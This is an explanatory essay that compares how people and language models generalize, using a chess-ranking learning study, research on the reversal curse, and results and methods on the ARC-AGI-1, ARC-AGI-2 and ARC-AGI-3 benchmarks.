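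Seventy-two people went through the training items 20 times online, with feedback after each answer and occasional breaks for arithmetic questions. They then answered the 40 questions twice without feedback. Han and McClelland analyzed only the 54 who got at least 80% of the training items right in the last four rounds.

The models were Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model, each with about 70 billion weights and all well behind current systems. The researchers fine-tuned them for 75 rounds with a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They repeated this five times for each of the 12 possible orders.

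| | People | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to exceed 90% on training items | 10 | 35 |
| Accuracy on training items at the end | 97% | 100% |
| Test score when Einstein ranked above Presley | 90.4% | 78.5% |
| Test score when Presley ranked above Einstein | 85.8% | 72.8% |

The main difference, which the averages hide, is that people did well on every kind of question, while the fine-tuned models remembered every training item but only matched chance on the reversals. The models did better on chains, especially those linking the best player to the worst. Han and McClelland suspect that the players at the two ends are easier to learn. In the example, Lincoln is better in every comparison he appears in and Kennedy is worse in every one of his, so a learner can rank the two without linking any facts.

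Han and McClelland also conclude that expectations influenced people less than they influenced models, but the evidence for this is weak. When Presley ranked above Einstein, the average score was 4.6 points lower for people and 5.8 points lower for the fine-tuned models. The difference was statistically reliable only for the models, but a study of 54 people could easily miss a real effect of that size.

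### How the best participants reorganized the facts

After the test, participants wrote down the ranking and reported how much they'd had it in mind. Twenty-nine said they had relied on it heavily while learning, and 37 said they had during the test. Han and McClelland call these people "rankers". The others seem to have memorized separate facts and looked for the relevant ones for each question.

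Nobody had told participants to build a ranking, but those who did scored about ten percentage points higher than the others, with the largest advantage on chains. They also took about the same time on every kind of question, while the others slowed down for reversals and most chains. However, more able or attentive people may be more likely both to build a ranking and to score well, so the ranking may not account for the whole difference.

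An experiment with Llama 3.1 suggests that the ranking itself helps. When the prompt included the ranking, the model answered almost perfectly and wrote about the same amount of reasoning for each question. When the prompt included only the separate facts needed for a question, the model scored lower, at about the human level, and wrote more if the question required a longer chain of facts. The models didn't form a ranking on their own when the prompt held five rounds of all the training items, and they scored below people even when they reasoned step by step.

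### How fair the comparison is

People already knew English, including that "better" and "worse" are opposites, and the models had learned this in pretraining. Both knew the five names, but not their invented order. By the end, the models remembered the training items slightly better than people did, so poor memory or too little practice can't explain why the models failed on the reversals. The experiment therefore isolates what a learner can do with facts it has already learned.

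Other conditions favored people. Someone in a paid study probably expects a test and can prepare for it, while fine-tuning only rewards the right answer to each training item. People could also think for as long as they liked before answering, but the fine-tuned models answered without writing out any reasoning. The comparison of learning speeds also depends partly on the fine-tuning settings the researchers chose.

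Leaving out 18 of the 72 participants also raised the human average. If those 18 had all guessed on the test, the average for all participants would have been about 79%, compared with about 76% for the fine-tuned models. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how well learners generalize from facts they know, but the human scores don't describe everyone who tried the task.

### The reversal curse

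The models also have trouble with reversals outside chess rankings. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" A language model trained only on sentences that put her name first may not be able to. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this failure its name.

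"The Reversal Curse" reports an experiment that fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 different wordings. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it never could, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models did no better. Adding other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible, didn't help either.

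Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those parents' names, it identified the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

Most language models learn to predict text from left to right. They calculate the probability of a passage as

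$$p(x_1, \dots, x_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where each *x* is a token. Training on "A is B" therefore makes B more likely after A. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, it doesn't directly train the model to predict A from B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also blames word order, after controlled experiments in which training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. The models in those experiments did understand what it means for one relation to be the inverse of another.

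*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that ordinary sentences are rarely reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something quite different when the two illnesses swap places. A model that reversed everything it read would make many mistakes. But it is still a failure when a model can't name the first woman in space, or can't infer from "A is better than B" that B is worse than A, which always follows.

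People also find some things harder in reverse, such as reciting the alphabet. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as extreme as the one they found in GPT-3, and Han and McClelland's participants had little trouble with reversals.

By 2026, the problem was much smaller for well-known facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text leading up to the fact and had it fill in the rest. On stored facts, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognize answers they had trouble producing. Reasoning may help because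 it lets a model think of several candidates and check each one in the direction it knows.

However, the web may state many of these facts in both orders, so the results don't show whether GPT-5 could reverse a fact it had seen in only one. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) controlled which order the models saw and found that ordinary next-word training left accuracy on reversed facts near zero. Their largest model had only 4 billion weights, and the models answered without reasoning first.

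### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact in its prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) systematically compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting those documents in its prompt. On Berglund's invented celebrities, the model reversed almost no facts correctly after fine-tuning, but almost all of them when the whole set was in the prompt.

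The difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge. The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because other facts supported the same answer. In-context learning still did better on reversals and two-step deductions, but it helped very little when the documents gave only a category's parent category, leaving the model to infer the rest.

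The study covers one model from 2024, and the nonsense words may have made the tasks harder. But the same model drew different inferences from the same information depending on how it received that information. So a failure after fine-tuning doesn't mean the model can't reason about the facts.

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", followed by the question "Who taught Aristotle?" The network can match "Aristotle" in the question to "Aristotle" in the sentence and find "Plato" nearby. If the network was instead fine-tuned on the sentence, the sentence is no longer in the prompt. The network has mainly learned to produce "Aristotle" after "Plato taught", which helps little when the question starts from Aristotle.

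Pretraining may also give models more practice at using facts flexibly in context. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, suggest that flexible use of earlier text helps a model predict what comes later in a document. They trained small models from scratch and gave some of them relevant earlier documents in their prompts. Those models did very well on new reversals, while the others scored near zero, although they remembered the facts and could reverse facts in a prompt. But when the researchers removed training documents that showed a fact in both directions, accuracy on new reversals was about 12%, even with the relevant documents in the prompt. Like Lake and Baroni's network, these models needed practice at learning in context.

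*Latent learning* takes its title from experiments with rats from the 1920s onward. Rats that weren't hungry ignored the food in a maze, but when they were hungry later, they ran straight to it. The paper describes a similar test in which AI agents practiced finding 15 of the 20 objects in a maze. The agents were much worse at finding the other five, even though they had passed them many times. Giving the agents records of relevant earlier trips helped, but they still found those five far less reliably than the 15 they had practiced on.

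### Training on the implications

If a model can work out what a fact implies when the fact is in its prompt, developers can save those inferences and train on them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and their co-authors prompted a model to rephrase and reverse single sentences, turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". They also gave it the whole training set and asked it what one document implied in light of the others. They then fine-tuned on both the original documents and the new text.

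This raised accuracy on reversals about the invented celebrities from almost zero to nearly perfect. On the nonsense categories, it often worked better than putting the documents in the prompt, and it even improved answers to rephrased versions of the original facts. Models still had difficulty inferring everything about a category from its parent category.

Like the rankers, the model in this procedure does extra work on the facts before anyone asks about them. This supports Knoche's expectation that the missing ideas will look like current methods with more computation. However, the rankers reorganized the facts without instructions, while the researchers had to tell the model what kinds of inference to write down. If the system instead fetches the original document when a question arrives, nobody has to guess which inferences will matter, but the system has to find the right document.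 In the *Latent learning* experiments, the researchers selected it for the model.

Other remedies change the training text or the training task. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact, which made them much better at reversing facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success rate on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing the mix of training data.

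Coda-Forno and colleagues tested a remedy that involves training a model to restore hidden words in a sentence. For example, the model might have to fill in the name in "___ was the first woman to travel to space". On invented celebrities, a version of BERT trained this way got 86.4% of reversals right, and a version of Google's Gemma 3 got 45%. Both fell to zero if training never hid the first name in a fact, so they still needed practice predicting that name.

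The researchers then compared the networks' internal activity for each fact and its reverse. The two patterns were far apart, and a simple classifier found no distinctive link between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that the networks store the two directions as separate facts, although a more complicated link could exist. A participant who remembers the chess ranking can answer all 40 questions from one list of five names.

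## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: finding a rule from a few examples

Solvers of ARC, Chollet's set of visual puzzles, have to find an unstated rule from a few examples, whereas learners in the chess study only had to connect facts they had already studied. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, now calls the original 2019 puzzles ARC-AGI-1, and it released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Every solver sees the same examples of each rule, so the puzzles come closer than most tests to comparing people and AI systems on equal data, although solvers can still differ a lot in what they have practiced beforehand.

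### One grid puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, most often three. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then sees a new input and has to draw its output. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt fails if even one cell is wrong.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) includes a puzzle in which colored rectangles with holes serve as a key. The other shapes in the grid also have holes, and each shape takes the color of the rectangle with the same number of holes. A solver has to notice that the holes matter, count them, and work out that the rectangles are the key. AI systems had great trouble with symbols like these, which get their meaning from the puzzle.

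Solving the puzzles requires only the priors Chollet had listed, such as those about objects, numbers and space, which children typically have by age four. It doesn't require language or facts about the world. Many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have a single rule, such as "objects fall down". ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine several, so they also test compositional generalization. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the colored objects, and fit each into the hole that matches its shape.

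### How people score

Two people who tested the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) cites a larger study in which the average person solved only 60.2% of a public set of 400 puzzles, although at least one participant solved 97.8% of them.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and his co-authors paid 407 members of the public to try candidate puzzles in person. On the puzzles that made the final set, 66% of attempts succeeded, or 75% when averaged puzzle by puzzle. Participants' occupations and their experience with math, programming or puzzles did not clearly predict their scores. The researchers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved for the final test sets, but a typical participant would still have missed a quarter to a third of the test.

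ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also take longer than ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a later, interactive version, reports average times of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 5 minutes for ARC-AGI-2. The 2025 paper reports a shorter average for ARC-AGI-2, 2.7 minutes.

### Test-time training, step by step

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through small programs. Developers then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but by early 2024 the best score was only about 34%. The best score rose quickly once competitors let their systems adapt to each puzzle.

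One way to do this is test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the examples of the very puzzle it has to solve. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, started with a language model that they had fine-tuned on other, artificial puzzles. For a new puzzle with three example pairs, their method works like this:

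1. Hide the output of one example, and have the model produce it from the other two pairs. Hiding each output in turn gives three practice questions, and reordering the examples gives more.
2. Augment these questions by rotating, flipping or recoloring all the grids in a question in the same way. This produces up to 250 practice questions.
3. Train a small set of added weights on them, so that the correct outputs become more likely.
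4. Give the model several rotated and flipped versions of the real question.
5. Undo the rotation or flip in each answer, so that all the answers can be compared.
6. Vote. The three most common answers under each transformation go through to a second round, and the two most common overall become the two attempts.

In simplified form, if *t* is a transformation such as a quarter turn, step 3 looks for the weights

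$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \sum_j -\log p_\theta\big(t(y_j) \mid t(x_j),\ t(\text{other examples})\big)$$

where $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the input and output of example *j*. Steps 4 and 5 then give one candidate answer for each transformation:

$$\hat{y}_t = t^{-1}\big(f_{\theta^*}(t(\text{examples}),\ t(x_{\text{new}}))\big)$$

The added weights are specific to one puzzle, and the next puzzle starts from the original model again.

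On 80 puzzles, this raised a small model's accuracy from 5% to 29%. Akyürek and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method. Without the rotations, flips and recoloring, the model solved 55% fewer puzzles. It solved 38% fewer when it practiced on single input-output pairs instead of questions that included examples, and 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one set of added weights. On the full public set, the method raised a larger model's accuracy from 18.3% to 47.1%. The best combination of their method with another team's programs and model reached about 62% on public puzzles, but only 47.5% on hidden ones.

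Franzen and colleagues, competing as "the ARChitects", won the 2024 competition with 53.5% on the hidden puzzles. Another team scored 55.5% but didn't publish its code, so it couldn't win. The ARChitects also used test-time training, but they replaced the vote with a different way of choosing answers. Their program builds possible output grids cell by cell and abandons any grid whose probability falls too low. It then shows the model each surviving grid, *s*, under every transformation of the puzzle, *q*, and multiplies the probabilities:

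$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_t p\big(t(s) \mid t(q)\big)$$

A correct answer should remain plausible however the puzzle is turned. Suppose one grid gets a probability of 0.5 from each of three viewpoints, and another gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. Multiplying the probabilities gives the first grid 0.125 and the second about 0.008, so the first wins even though the second has a higher probability from two of the viewpoints.

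### Searching before answering

Inference-time search means spending computation at the moment of answering to generate, test and revise candidate solutions. ARC suits this well because the examples provide a free check. A system can write a program, *g*, that might be the rule, run it on the example inputs, and keep it only if

$$g(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for every example } i$$

If a program fails, the system can compare its output with the correct grid and write a better version. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call this a refinement loop in *ARC Prize 2025*. One competitor's system wrote its candidate rules in Python, while another's wrote them in plain English.

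A model can also search by reasoning at length. In their written reasoning, some models propose a rule, find that it doesn't fit, and try another. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, used 138,000. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Chollet, writing from outside OpenAI, describes its o3 model as a search over possible chains of reasoning, guided by the underlying language model.

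In late 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at $20,000. The cost is uncertain, since Franzen and colleagues put it at $17. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting and solved almost none of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

A year later, the company Poetiq added a refinement loop to Gemini 3 Pro and raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%. The winner of the 2025 competition, NVARC, relied on test-time training and large amounts of artificial practice data. The table combines these results with figures from ARC Prize (2025) and ARC Prize's *Results*, its running list of scores. All the scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize doesn't publish, but the exact set varies.

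| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program search (2020 winner) | 17.0% | 1.6% | |
| ARChitects (2024 winner) | 56.0% | 2.5% | |
| o3, medium setting (May 2025) | 53.0% | 3.0% | |
| NVARC (2025 winner) | | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) | | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop (late 2025) | | 54% | $31 |
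| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 92.5% | |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | |

Chollet and his co-authors regard ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as noise, so the first three systems effectively failed the test. In May 2025, this was strong evidence that people generalize better. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 and assumed the same knowledge. People still solved most of the puzzles they tried, but systems that had solved more than half of ARC-AGI-1 solved almost none of ARC-AGI-2. The comparison favored people somewhat, because the designers looked for puzzles that are easy for humans and hard for AI. Fourteen months later, GPT-5.6 scored well above the typical human participant.

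### Practice on similar puzzles

The newer models may do well because they were trained on similar puzzles. ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think the puzzles as arrays of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colors, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. Chollet and colleagues infer that Gemini's training data included plenty of ARC material. They believe this helps models solve the hidden puzzles, which resemble the public ones, but they can't tell how much it helps or whether developers included the material on purpose.

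The blog post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* argues that if language models had learned general reasoning from ARC-AGI-1, they would also have done well on ARC-AGI-2. Because they didn't, it concludes that they had learned to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and that the later gains on ARC-AGI-2 probably also came from artificial practice puzzles. But the drop in scores alone doesn't prove this. ARC-AGI-2 takes people several times as long as ARC-AGI-1, so even a solver with some general reasoning ability might have done much worse on it.

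Practice on similar puzzles isn't always enough either. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) found that fine-tuning on ARC puzzles improved language models but left their accuracy below 10%. A small network documented on the Hugging Face page *arc tiny transformer models* got 9% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after its main training. It got 47.75% with test-time training and many augmented versions of each question.

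Small networks trained only on ARC data are useful here because we know what they were trained on. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) built CompressARC, a network that starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It looks for the most compact description of the examples that also fills in the missing grid. CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, with about 20 minutes of computation for each.

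Two other small networks solved a fifth to a quarter of ARC-AGI-1 without practice on other puzzles, and practice roughly doubled their scores. The network in the blog post got 20% when it trained on each puzzle separately and 44% when it trained on many puzzles together. The image network in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) got 26.4% from test-time training alone and 54.5% when it had first trained on 400 other puzzles.

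Little of this carried over to the harder set. CompressARC got 4% on ARC-AGI-2, the blog post's network 7%, and the image network 8.3%. These networks are tiny, so their low scores don't show that practice on ARC-AGI-1 would help a large model just as little. A small network doesn't necessarily learn from little practice, either. The Tiny Recursive Model, another small network, got 45% on ARC-AGI-1 by repeatedly revising its own answer. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that its training takes about 750,000 updates with 768 examples each. That is 576 million presentations, mostly of altered copies of the same puzzles.

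On ARC Prize's list, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, both from August 2026, each score 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but on ARC-AGI-2 Grok scores 67.1% and Qwen scores 42.4%. This is close to a comparison of how well they generalize, but without knowing what each model trained on, we can't tell whether Grok generalizes better or has practiced more on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2. Practice probably explains part of the rise from 3% to 95.8%, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

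### Treating the grids as images

Language models may also have done badly because they couldn't see the puzzles properly. A person sees at once that one cell is directly above another, but when a grid 30 cells wide is written out row by row, those two cells are 30 numbers apart. If this were the main obstacle, the human lead on ARC would reflect an advantage in perception more than in finding rules.

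Hu and colleagues tested this idea by treating each puzzle as turning one picture into another. Their network has only 18 million weights. They place each grid on a larger canvas at a random position and size so that the network learns to ignore a pattern's position and size. The network also processes small square patches and tracks rows and columns separately. Together, these visual assumptions raised accuracy from 26.8% to 54.5%. Combining several networks raised it to 60.4%, about the average person's score in the larger human study.

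The blog post's author found a similar effect. His network's score dropped from 44% to 24% when it received each cell's position in a single sequence instead of by row and column. But showing a language model the picture doesn't necessarily help. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* found that GPT-4o did best with text alone and that models working from images did very badly. The small networks did better because they had the right assumptions about space built in, which is closer to giving them a human prior than giving them vision.

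Perception therefore explains a good part of the early failures on ARC-AGI-1, but much less of those on ARC-AGI-2. With the same visual assumptions, Hu and colleagues scored 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, or 11.1% when they combined several networks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% even though it received the grids as numbers.

Part of the image network's success also came from voting. With one view of each puzzle and one guess, it solved 35.9%. Voting over 510 resized and shifted views raised this to 49.8%, and a second guess raised it to 54.5%. An answer with nearly every cell right can still fail, so removing stray errors by voting helps a lot on this test. People presumably make fewer such errors once they know the rule.

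### Buying accuracy with computation

Some of the scores might reflect computing power more than ability, which was a real problem on ARC-AGI-1. Between them, the teams in the 2020 competition solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute force, with programs that tried enormous numbers of combinations. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half the test might not require efficient abstract reasoning. They designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist brute force, and the 2020 winner's program solved only 1.6% of it.

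Search guided by a language model can still be expensive. Raising the o3 preview's score from 76% to 88% multiplied its cost by a hundred, and Poetiq's loop multiplied Gemini's cost by 38 to gain 23 points. Human testers of ARC-AGI-2 earned at least $115 for 90 minutes, so a typical attempt of 2.3 minutes cost about $3, plus a $5 bonus if it succeeded.

But high scores don't always require much computation. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a 2026 solver with no neural network. It evolves small programs, favoring short ones that reproduce the examples, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to decide what to try. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each, at a cost of $0.000035. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard,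 compared with 24% for NVARC in the 2025 final. The paper is self-published, and the two competition scores may come from different hidden puzzles.

AlexNot's result suggests that progress on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require massive spending. It also makes low scores harder to interpret, because a system can solve more than one puzzle in eight without learning anything from training data. AlexNot's designers supplied the useful priors by hand, as EMPA's designers did for video games.

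Prices have also fallen. A 2026 newsletter article, *reasoning for a tenth of a cent*, which relies on material from the AI company Pathway, reports that a cheap setting of GPT-5.6 gets 34.2% on ARC-AGI-1 for less than one cent per puzzle. That is about the best score anyone had in early 2024. Such figures leave out what the developer spent on pretraining, a complaint made in the 67-cent blog post. The total in that post includes all the training and all the answers, but its network practices on the examples of every test puzzle at once, whereas a person normally works on one puzzle at a time.

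In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on these puzzles, but that matching human efficiency would still take new ideas. Later scores fit their claim about accuracy. Computation is also different from data, and Chollet's formula doesn't count computation. A system that searches for an hour has still seen only the three examples a person sees, so the search makes it slow or expensive but not less sample-efficient on that puzzle.

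### Whether adapting to a puzzle counts as generalization

Test-time training is a kind of fine-tuning, so a score after it doesn't measure only what the model learned earlier. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) treats the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, as part of the solver along with the network. This is a reasonable way to compare AI systems with people, who also learn from a puzzle's examples before they answer. The examples are part of the question, and the system never trains on the answer to the new grid. If the system gets that grid right, it has generalized as a whole, even though the network couldn't have done so with its weights fixed.

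Search doesn't remove the need to generalize either, because checking a program against the examples only shows that it works on those grids. Suppose that in all three examples the largest shape also has the most holes, and it turns red. One program might recolor the largest shape and another the shape with the most holes. Both fit the examples, but they give different answers if the largest shape in the new grid isn't the one with the most holes. The solver needs some prior to choose between them, as in the cow and grass example.

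These methods can replace the ability to cope without new examples. ARC gives the solver several correct answers for each new rule, while an image classifier shown a cow on a beach for the first time gets none. Chollet and colleagues similarly say that AI reasoning in general works reliably where a model's training covers the subject and the task provides feedback that a program can check. They add that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way, which seems too strong given how rarely people's skills transfer to distant subjects.

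The 2024 and 2025 systems also retained little from one test puzzle to the next, although they matched people on *m* in the formula *n* + *km*, the handful of examples for each new rule. When Hu and colleagues trained their network on all the test puzzles together, its accuracy fell by about ten points, possibly because the extra training made it forget what it had learned earlier.

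## ARC-AGI-3: learning an environment by acting in it

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give the solver a few examples of each rule. In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, the solver has to gather its own evidence by acting. The benchmark is a set of 135 small computer games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts. Models receive the grid as text, with a short prompt telling them that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

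According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers relied only on basic priors like those in the earlier puzzles, including a sense of how things fall and bounce. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". The games therefore lack many of the cues that Dubey and colleagues had to hide in their platform game.

The designers also checked that the games differed from one another by comparing the programs that solve them. Suppose two games each need a 200-line program. If a single program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both, the games are probably too similar.

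ARC Prize published 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder, and their rules overlap little with those of the public ones. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 of the hidden games.

### The action-efficiency score

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, which is how many actions an agent needs in a new environment compared with a person. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the current rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* give the agent

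$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

for that level. When people need 10 actions, an agent that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Without the square, the second agent would get 50% and the third 10%. ARC Prize wanted a harsher penalty for agents that try things blindly. (The formula in the original paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text of the paper also gives 115% as the maximum.)

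Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first level makes up 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the fifth. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The total for a game can't exceed 100%, and the final score is the average over all games.

Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes before each one. Moves that it only simulates don't count, which matches Knoche's view of imagined practice rather than Byrnes's. In the earlier formula, *n* + *km*, the score measures *m*, the experience needed for each new situation, but not the amount of prior training.

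The human baseline, *h*, has changed since the launch. It was originally the second-best result among ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. That made luck too important, because on at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest route before the player had any way of knowing. ARC Prize now uses the median result among players who finished the level, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. It also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%, so that a very good player can make up for one weak level. The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

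### What people score

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one, usually out of about ten who tried. The designers revised or left out games that were too hard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study in which 458 members of the public played in 90-minute sessions, with one attempt at each game. They earned about $130 per session, plus $5 for each game they finished.

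Human testers finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. In *momom2's shortform*, a LessWrong user read a range of 40–80% off the paper's graphs and called the contrast between "100%" for people and "<1%" for AI "basically p-hacking".

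The headline exaggerated the gap, because it compared each model's average score with whether anyone could finish each game. But the squared penalty doesn't explain why the models did so badly. An agent that finished every level using five times as many actions as people would score 4%. The models scored below 1%, so they must have been getting stuck early in most games, not just using too many actions.

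### Scores below 1%

In the paper's April 2026 version, the launch scores are 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. A small image network won a 2025 preview contest with 12.58% by learning which actions changed the screen and trying those. That contest used only three hidden games, so its scores aren't comparable with the launch scores.

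In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at why two newer models still scored only 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared 160 recordings of public games with written solutions, and people checked the findings. Three kinds of failure were common:

- **Seeing an effect without seeing its use.** In a game about copying a painted pattern, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container to match the pattern and then dip it.
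- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout. Models also saw Tetris, Frogger and Pong in games with quite different rules. People in Dubey's experiment made a similar mistake when they assumed that the princess was the goal.
- **Winning a level for the wrong reason.** Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game in 37 actions, believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push things, but it kept clicking on the targets. The first level had been easy enough to win with a false rule, just as the background was a good enough guide to cows and camels until the pairings changed.

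Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it.

### Forgetting between moves

Some of GPT-5.5's indecision may have come from the harness, the software around a model that determines what it remembers between moves and which tools it can use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 screens at most.

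OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, not far below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, while producing a sixth as much output. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the original set-up wasn't a fair test of whether people learn better than a model.

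The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark, but objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Opus 5 is doubtful because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder hidden ones.

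ARC Prize had already tested a purpose-built harness, a program from a team at Duke University that let a model run code to search its record of past moves. The team could see only three of the public games while building it. The program raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. Neither game was among those three, although The Decoder described tr87 as a known game. Half the people who tried tr87 finished it, compared with one in seven for bp35, so the program may have failed on bp35 because that game is harder. ARC Prize concluded that success with such programs doesn't carry over to unseen games, but this comparison shows only that the program's benefits were uneven.

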